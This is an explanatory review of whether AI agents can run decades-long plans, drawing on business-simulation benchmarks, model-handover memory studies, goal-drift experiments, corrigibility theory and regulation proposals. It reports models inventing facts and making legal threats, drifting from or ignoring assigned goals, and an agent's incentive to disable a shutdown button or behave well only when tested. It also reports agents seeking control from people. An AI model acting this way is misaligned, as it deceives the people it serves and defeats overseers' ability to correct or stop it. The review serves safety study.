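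A 50% success rate is also a low standard for planning a sea wall. Suppose a plan has fifty yearly reviews, and a serious mistake in any of them would ruin it. An agent that handles each review correctly 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of getting through all fifty. For a 90% chance, it would need to be right 99.8% of the time. The METR researcher estimates that measuring even 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Nobody could build such a set of 100,000-hour tasks or pay people to attempt them.

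### Running a simulated business

Simulations can compress calendar time. Several research groups have put agents in charge of invented companies, where an early decision can have consequences months later. In the first well-known example, Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a vending machine. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models in Vending-Bench fell into loops of failure from which they rarely recovered. In Vending-Bench and its successor, Vending-Bench 2, some models invented facts and some made legal threats.

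He et al. object that Vending-Bench gives feedback too quickly, since an agent that sets a bad price sees sales fall the next day. Another weakness is that a language model plays the suppliers, and an agent can win them over with promises no real supplier would believe. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) raises this problem and uses explicit rules to decide almost everything in its own simulation. The table compares the two newer tests.

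| | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated span | 1 year | 500 days |
| Decisions | Hundreds of turns | About 71 weekly rounds, with any number of actions in each |
| Starting cash | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Runs per model | 3 | 3 |
| Models that ended with more than they started with | 5 of 12, on average | 3, in their best runs |
| Comparison | A rule that takes the best-paid job and puts everyone on it | A rule-based program, which beat every model |

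In YC-Bench, the agent accepts contracts and assigns staff to them. Completing a contract permanently raises wages but also builds the client's trust, which can halve the work needed on later contracts. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients. These contracts pay well, but the work grows after the agent accepts, so the agent will almost certainly miss the deadline and pay a penalty. The agent is never told which clients are dishonest.

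Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 (a Chinese model) with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven of the 12 models lost money on average. The successful models concentrated on one or two clients early and were visibly ahead after about two simulated months. Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and half of the models accepted jobs from such clients more often than random choice would have.

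The evidence against dishonest clients was fairly easy to interpret. If a job for an honest client fails 20% of the time and a job for a dishonest one fails 95% of the time, two failures in two jobs raise the chance that a client is dishonest from 32% to 91%. But the agents could see only their latest 20 turns and their notes in a permanent notebook, and in two-thirds of the runs they never recorded a client to avoid. How well a model used the notebook was the best predictor of its success.

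The 20-turn memory limit in YC-Bench was deliberate, and an agent with a longer memory might do better. A planner working over decades would still depend on written records like those of London's flood planners, since no one expects the same AI system to be in use throughout. But most agents in YC-Bench did not even record which clients had cost them money.

CEO-Bench is more demanding. The agent runs a software company that starts with no customers, and it has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, advertising, research and negotiating. It can't observe how satisfied its customers are, so it has to infer this from cancellations, support records and simulated social media. A fall in quality may hurt the company only later, as customers leave and its reputation worsens. Customers' tastes also drift, the economy goes through cycles, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect.

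Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the starting $1 million, and none of them did so reliably. Most of the other models went bankrupt before the 500 days were over. Choosing each model's best run overstates its performance, because a model with a one-in-three chance of making money in a single run has a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three runs.

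The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted many customers, but it became passive once it had cash in reserve and had lost all its customers partway through the simulation. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, turned early to cutting costs and saving cash. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. The strongest agents wrote programs that forecast cancellations and future cash under several scenarios, but they could forecast well and still manage the company worse than a set of rules.

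The rule-based program may have had an unfair advantage if its developers knew how the simulated market worked. Its success still resembles the Boston case, where a simple rule about when to start building would have avoided the errors in elaborate demand forecasts. An agent could write such a rule at the start and follow it, which would give it fewer chances to lose track of the plan, but it would then have to detect if the rule stopped working.

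Companies have released more capable models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Although the simulations cover a short span, CEO-Bench has more rounds of decisions than a fifty-year plan with yearly reviews. The simulations do leave out changes that their designers did not think of. CEO-Bench includes competitors and economic cycles from the start, but Perth's engineers had no reason in 1976 to include a permanent shift in rainfall in their plans.

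### Practising for plans that last decades

Some researchers doubt that AI systems can learn to handle such plans, because the systems learn by practising a task many times and nobody can repeat a fifty-year task often enough. According to AI Futures Project, Cotra made a version of this argument in 2020. She defined a task's "effective horizon length" as the amount of data a system must process to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse at the task. The length grows if results take a long time to arrive, if they depend heavily on luck or if the important events are rare, and all three are true of a plan for a city's water.

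Testing a change to an AI planner that raises its plans' success rate from 50% to 55% would take about 3,200 plans, half made with the change and half without it. That many would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence level. If 3,200 cities agreed to take part, researchers could run all the plans at once, but the results of fifty-year plans would still take fifty years. The experiment would also test only one change, and training a modern system involves a very large number of small changes, each building on the last.

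Training on the results of shorter tasks avoids the wait, and skill may carry over from them. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that how easy a task is to check is a matter of degree. In his view, the usual training methods still work when checking is slow but take longer, and AI systems apply what they learn on easily checked tasks to others. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. The improvement in METR's test-design task fits this view. But Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and it cautioned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much.

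Todd's argument is stronger for tasks that take weeks to check than for those that take decades. A company can wait a month for the result of a research project, but it can't wait until 2076 for the result of a fifty-year plan, so an agent would have to learn nearly everything about long plans from shorter ones. Some of the necessary skills would probably carry over, such as keeping good notes and checking assumptions, and YC-Bench shows that models differ greatly in them. It is harder to see how practice on one-year tasks would teach an agent when to abandon a policy that has worked for twenty years.

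Developers could also train agents in a simulator, where decades pass quickly. The program that planned Manhattan's flood defences was trained on about 80,000 scenarios of sea level up to 2100, or roughly six million simulated years. This solves the shortage of trials, but the agent learns how the simulator behaves, and more training can't correct the simulator's errors. If every simulated city council approves the sea wall on time, the agent will never learn to start early in case a council refuses. Simulators are therefore most useful for systems that people understand well, such as tides and reservoirs, and least useful for politics.

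Another reply is that humans also get only one trial. Nobody has carried out a fifty-year plan twice, and few people stay in charge of one throughout. AI Futures Project cites Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, with at most a vague idea of the final result. A reader of the article suggested that the practical limit for people is about five years, the time it takes to serve a political term or develop a new car. London's planners check their flood indicators every five years, so even their plan to 2100 is partly a series of shorter plans.

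AI Futures Project thinks people have two advantages over AI systems: they learn from far fewer examples, and evolution has prepared them for long pursuits such as seeking mates and avoiding predators. However, AI systems have read about more long plans than any person could, including plans that failed. These accounts are an imperfect substitute for experience because their writers usually knew the outcome and made the mistakes look more obvious than they were at the time. Human planners learn from the same accounts, yet they took more than twenty years to end the one-child policy.

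## What an AI planner would need to correct itself

An AI planner wouldn't have to get a fifty-year plan right at the start. It might still keep the plan on course by finding its mistakes and correcting them in time. That claim depends on five premises:

1. The planner records its assumptions and probabilities in a form that someone can score decades later.
2. It notices when its model of the world is wrong, as well as when its estimates are off.
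3. It can still act on what it learns.
4. The record, the reasons for past decisions and the duty to review them survive when a new model replaces the old one.
5. It can tell a mistaken belief from a changed goal, and someone with legitimate authority decides which goals may change.

### A record that someone can score

An AI planner could easily leave a better record than the futurists of the 1960s did. For the coastal city, a useful entry would give the assumed sea-level rise of 4 mm a year, the probability the planner gave it, the data behind it, the decisions that depend on it and the measured trend that would count against it. The entry should also name the model that wrote it and the instructions it was following. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) reports that such details help people trace later errors to their source.

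A planner may write a lot and still leave out what a later reader needs. Goyal and Ray had two small language models store 48 invented histories in several formats. Each model then answered 160 questions about each history, using either its own records or the other model's. With records in a fixed format, which might list a project, the word "deadline" and a date, the models answered 84 to 99% of the questions correctly. It hardly mattered which model had written the records. With free-form notes, they answered only 34 to 48% correctly. About 80% of the notes' shortfall arose when the models wrote them, mostly because the models left out or garbled facts.

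However, a fixed format holds only the kinds of facts its designers thought of, and Goyal and Ray designed theirs to fit the test. A form drawn up in Perth in 1976 might have had a space for yearly rainfall but none for the path of winter storms. Keeping the original data as well would partly solve this, because a later reader could look for things the form left out. The planner should also be unable to edit old entries, because otherwise it could improve its score by rewriting its forecasts.

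### A wrong model of the world

Current AI systems can work out rules they haven't been told, at least in small artificial worlds. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 text games with hidden rules. In one, the player must set two dials to match the lamps, then press buttons in the right order before time runs out. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, averaged 2.2 points out of 5 when it played a game once with no information. When it played eight times and remembered everything, it averaged 4.6 over the last four attempts.

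But those agents knew from the start that they didn't know the rules. A planner whose list of models omits the true one is more like Perth's engineers, who thought they knew how rainfall behaved.

A city could ask a second AI system to check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how much the models share, because Spiro measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answer about 50% to every question will have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if all they have in common is that neither knows the answers.

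Multiple-choice questions provide clearer evidence that models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate overall.

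Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often a second model will miss the first one's mistakes. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model checks another's work, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, the second model would catch 90% of the first one's mistakes. It would catch only 58% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same model family, and 67% at 0.26, their figure for pairs from different families. In their tests, the models' accuracy affected the number of shared errors more than choosing a different family, which made almost no difference.

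Contradictions reveal some shared errors. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are as consistent as if they had accepted only the true one. Two AI planners could likewise both wrongly accept that Perth's dry years were an ordinary drought, with no contradiction to reveal the error.

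A city therefore needs checks that don't depend on what the models learned in training. Measurements are the best of these, as long as the planner records beforehand what results it expects. Human reviewers can also help, although they too may share a wrong assumption.

### Acting on what it learns

A planner may discover a mistake too late to build anything useful, or, like the trustees of Social Security, it may lack the authority to act. Even with enough time and authority, an AI agent can fail to undo earlier decisions.

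In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They built a simulation in which an agent manages an investment fund in quarterly steps. The agent can drift through action, by buying the wrong shares, or through inaction, by keeping shares that no longer serve the goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the simulation to test newer models. In one test, the instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 quarters and then maximise profit. A weak model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund until ten quarters after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable companies, but did not sell the old low-emission shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten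 quarters.

An agent that fails to sell shares in a simulation may do worse with a half-built dam. Selling the shares takes one command, but a city that stops building the wrong dam has to cancel contracts and disappoint people. More explicit instructions helped some models. In a related test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when its instructions stated that the budget included shares it already held. An AI planner should similarly have instructions to review existing commitments as well as new spending.

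### Handing over to a new model

Developers now replace their models within months. If a new model took over a fifty-year plan every six months, about 100 models would manage it in turn.

Suppose the coastal city's plan assumes that the sea is rising by 4 mm a year when the true rate is 8 mm, and a new model takes over every five years. Each model starts with the plan's 10% probability that the rate is 8 mm, studies only the readings from its own five years, and passes on only a short conclusion. Even if those readings show a trend of exactly 8 mm a year, the model raises the probability only to 11% and reports that little has changed. The next model starts again from 10%, so after twenty years none of the four models has found the error.

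Passing on the exact probability would barely help, since the fourth model would give 8 mm a probability of only 14%, while a single model with all twenty years of readings would give it 98%. The short summaries omit the sea level in each period, and most of the evidence is in the change in level from one period to the next.

Liu measured a similar loss in the games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough space to state all the rules. All six models learned less in the chain, and for four of them the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

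Most of this loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the games where each had lost most. For a weaker model, they recovered 40%. Asking the writers to list what they had confirmed and what was still uncertain made little difference. When a note contained a wrong fact, the two strongest models corrected it in the next note only 16% and 20% of the time, and repeated it 60% and 49% of the time.

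The city should therefore give each new model:

- the original measurements, including those that seemed unimportant
- every past forecast, with its date and probability
- the reasons for each decision and the options that planners rejected
- the work under way, what it would cost to stop, and the last safe date for each coming decision
- the goals, who set them and who may change them
- the date of the next review and the people entitled to demand one sooner

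If only the notes survive, a better model may be unable to repair them. Goyal and Ray tried rewriting notes without the original histories in 48 cases, and accuracy never came within 10% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original histories, one model succeeded in 34 cases, but the other always ran out of space before finishing.

A full history can also mislead a successor. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one language model take over from another partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to copy its predecessor's habits. In the shopping tasks, a model that often mentioned checking its work did so much less after reading a smaller model's history. When this model took over with the full history, it completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks, compared with 29.9% when it received summaries.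 It would have done better still with its own history. A full history was best when a weaker model took over from a stronger one, but upgrades usually replace a weaker model with a stronger one.

These results seem to conflict with Liu's, but Liu's agents were all copies of the same model and their records left out their reasoning. A city could keep the full record and have one copy of the new model write a fresh summary for another copy that runs the plan. The new model could also forecast sea level from the measurements before seeing its predecessor's forecast, and a large disagreement between the two forecasts would trigger a review. Nobody has tested this procedure on a long plan, and it would fail if both models made the same mistake.

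A successor can inherit goal drift too. Menon and colleagues told agents to maximise profit while sending them messages about environmental damage. Newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly on their own. But Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently stayed with the original goal. The risk also depends on the task. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order.

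Some researchers store an agent's memory as learned numbers instead of text. In *RPMem* (2026), such a memory still worked after they replaced the underlying model halfway through, but accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with a memory system trained for the new model. People can't read this kind of memory to check why a planner made a decision, so a city would still need written records.

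A written record also can't enforce reviews. A new model might overlook the instruction to review the plan or conclude that nothing needs changing. The city could have its own staff start each review on a fixed date, whichever model is in use, and let them reject the planner's conclusion.

### Mistaken beliefs and changed goals

Suppose that in 2046 the council tells its AI planner to stop raising the sea wall. The council may have learned that the sea is rising more slowly than expected, which the planner can check against sea-level readings. Or it may have decided it would rather keep the beach, which is a change of goal that is the elected council's to make. If the message came from a property developer pretending to be the council, the planner should refuse.

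Menon and colleagues tested part of this ability. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed the standing instructions set by the system's operator to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet did switch when it could reason at length first. In another test, a user's message contradicted the operator's goal from the start, and the standard version of Sonnet consistently followed the user.

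Sonnet therefore responded wrongly to both changes, accepting only the one it should have ignored. The two tests were not closely matched, because the operator's change came unannounced after a long history of pursuing the other goal. Neither test required an agent to decide whether an instruction reflected a new belief or a new goal.

An AI planner could correct a plan more easily if its records clearly distinguished goals from means. Boston's goal was a reliable water supply, and diverting the Connecticut River was only a means to it. A planner that recorded the diversion as the goal might have defended it even after demand fell. But records can't settle every case, since people often discover what they value only when they see what a plan would make them give up.

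### Stable goals can preserve mistakes

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could eventually hold goals stable for millions of years. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution run by such systems could store its goals in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would have had no chance to drift. It could also take a majority vote among many copies of the system with different experiences.

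Voting works well against random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have is about 1 in 100,000. But voting won't correct a mistake that all five copies share from the start.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, and they are more confident that computers can preserve information than that AI systems can avoid drift. An AI system has to keep learning to act well in a changing world, and learning may change its values. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, counts lock-in among the weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history. But stability is far easier to achieve for fifty years than for a million, so a city might achieve enough of it even if the million-year claim is wrong.

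Such a city would also lose the turnover of leaders, which is one of the ways people correct old plans. Finnveden and colleagues list the ageing and death of leaders among the past causes of instability, but new leaders may also have helped to correct China's one-child policy.

One answer is to let a goal change only through an approved procedure. Finnveden and colleagues give democratic voting and moral reflection as examples. The planner could then revise its forecasts and methods freely, while only a council vote could change the level of flood protection. But the planner would have to accept the vote even when it was confident that the council was wrong.

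### Planners that accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. Corrigibility is attractive because developers would not have to specify everything people value before using the system. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more neutral safety target that keeps the system open to correction or shutdown if it goes wrong.

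It is hard to give an agent this property by adjusting its rewards. Suppose a planner values finishing a pipeline at 100 and being stopped at 0, and there is a 20% chance that officials will press a stop button. Leaving the button alone is worth 80 to the planner on average, and disabling it is worth 100. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that such results follow from ordinary maximisation of expected value.

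Developers could give the planner a reward for being stopped. Suppose continuing the plan is worth 100 to it. If the reward for being stopped is 110, the planner has a reason to get the shutdown button pressed and may provoke officials into pressing it. If the reward is exactly 100, the planner has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button reduces its reward by 1, the planner gets 99 with maintenance and 100 without it. Soares and colleagues also want the shutdown behaviour to pass to any new systems the agent creates, which matters a great deal for a plan with 100 handovers. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes meeting all these conditions together as an open problem.

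A planner that is unsure of its plan has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the plan will do 100 units of good and a 30% chance that it will do 300 units of harm. Officials have an off switch, and the planner expects them to stop the plan if, and only if, it is harmful. Keeping the switch then has an expected value of 70, and disabling it has an expected value of −20. But if the planner becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, and expects officials to stop even a good plan 10% of the time, keeping the switch has an expected value of 89 and disabling it has an expected value of 96. A planner that is confident in a false model of the world would therefore have little reason to accept the correction it needs.

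These calculations describe an agent that consistently maximises a fixed quantity. The models that Menon and colleagues tested were much less consistent, but the researchers warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility. Training a planner to hold its goals more firmly could therefore make it harder to correct.

A perfectly corrigible planner would also accept bad corrections. A council facing an election might order it to cancel flood defences that will matter only in thirty years. The city could require a public vote and a waiting period for changes to the planner's goals, while allowing officials to stop work at once if they suspect a fault. The vote and waiting period would protect the plan from hasty changes but delay justified ones.

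### Whether anyone can test a long-term planner

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. If an advanced agent aims to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to take control from them when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues think other kinds of long-term planning agents have this incentive too, and that tests are unlikely to reveal it.

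Testing is difficult because a realistic test may give the agent a real opportunity to escape control, as CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) points out. In a safe test, a capable agent may realise that the opportunity is fake and behave well until it meets a real one.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is dangerous, meaning that it would take a real opportunity to do harm. Suppose also that a dangerous agent recognises a test 90% of the time and fails only when it doesn't recognise it. If it recognises each test independently, passing ten tests lowers the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 26%. But if the same clue gives away all ten tests, so that the agent recognises either all of them or none, passing them lowers the probability only to 47%. More tests of the same kind would then provide almost no further evidence.

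Tests can still safely find other faults, such as the goal drift that Menon and colleagues found. The agents they tested had no obvious reason to hide their failures, although in some transcripts the models suspected a test. Finnveden and colleagues hope that developers will one day read an AI system's thoughts directly. That would help with an agent that behaves well only during tests, but developers would need to know that they were reading them correctly.

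A city can also avoid building the kind of agent that worries Cohen and colleagues. Its AI adviser could recommend a plan to 2076 while developers reward it only for the quality of this year's analysis. The adviser would then have little to gain from controlling events in later decades, though it might learn to tell reviewers what they want to hear. *Position* (2025) calls for regulation of AI agents based on their "autonomous action sequences", and a city could limit how many steps an agent takes before a person has to approve the next one. The delay would matter little for a water plan with yearly reviews, because a council has months to consider each proposal. It would matter more in work that needs quick decisions, where people would have stronger reasons to let the agent act alone.

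### The evidence for each need

| Need | Shown so far? | Span tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that a later model can use | Partly | One change of model | 84–99% correct answers with a fixed format, 34–48% with notes (Goyal and Ray) |
| Noticing a wrong model of the world | Only in small worlds with fixed rules | Eight attempts at a game | Agents worked out hidden rules (Liu), but models share errors (Gorbett and colleagues) |
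| Acting on what it learns | By one model consistently | 13 simulated years | GPT-5.1 replaced old holdings, while most others kept some (Menon and colleagues) |
| Keeping knowledge through handovers | Partly | Seven handovers | Chains learned less than single agents, and full records recovered much of the loss for strong models (Liu) |
| Keeping the duty to review through handovers | No | None | No direct test |
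| Following a legitimate change of goal | By some models | About six simulated years | GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3-235B did not (Menon and colleagues) |
| Telling a mistaken belief from a changed goal | No | None | No direct test |
| Accepting correction when it has a reason to resist | No | None | Theory identifies the difficulty (Soares and colleagues), and tests may not reveal it (Cohen and colleagues) |
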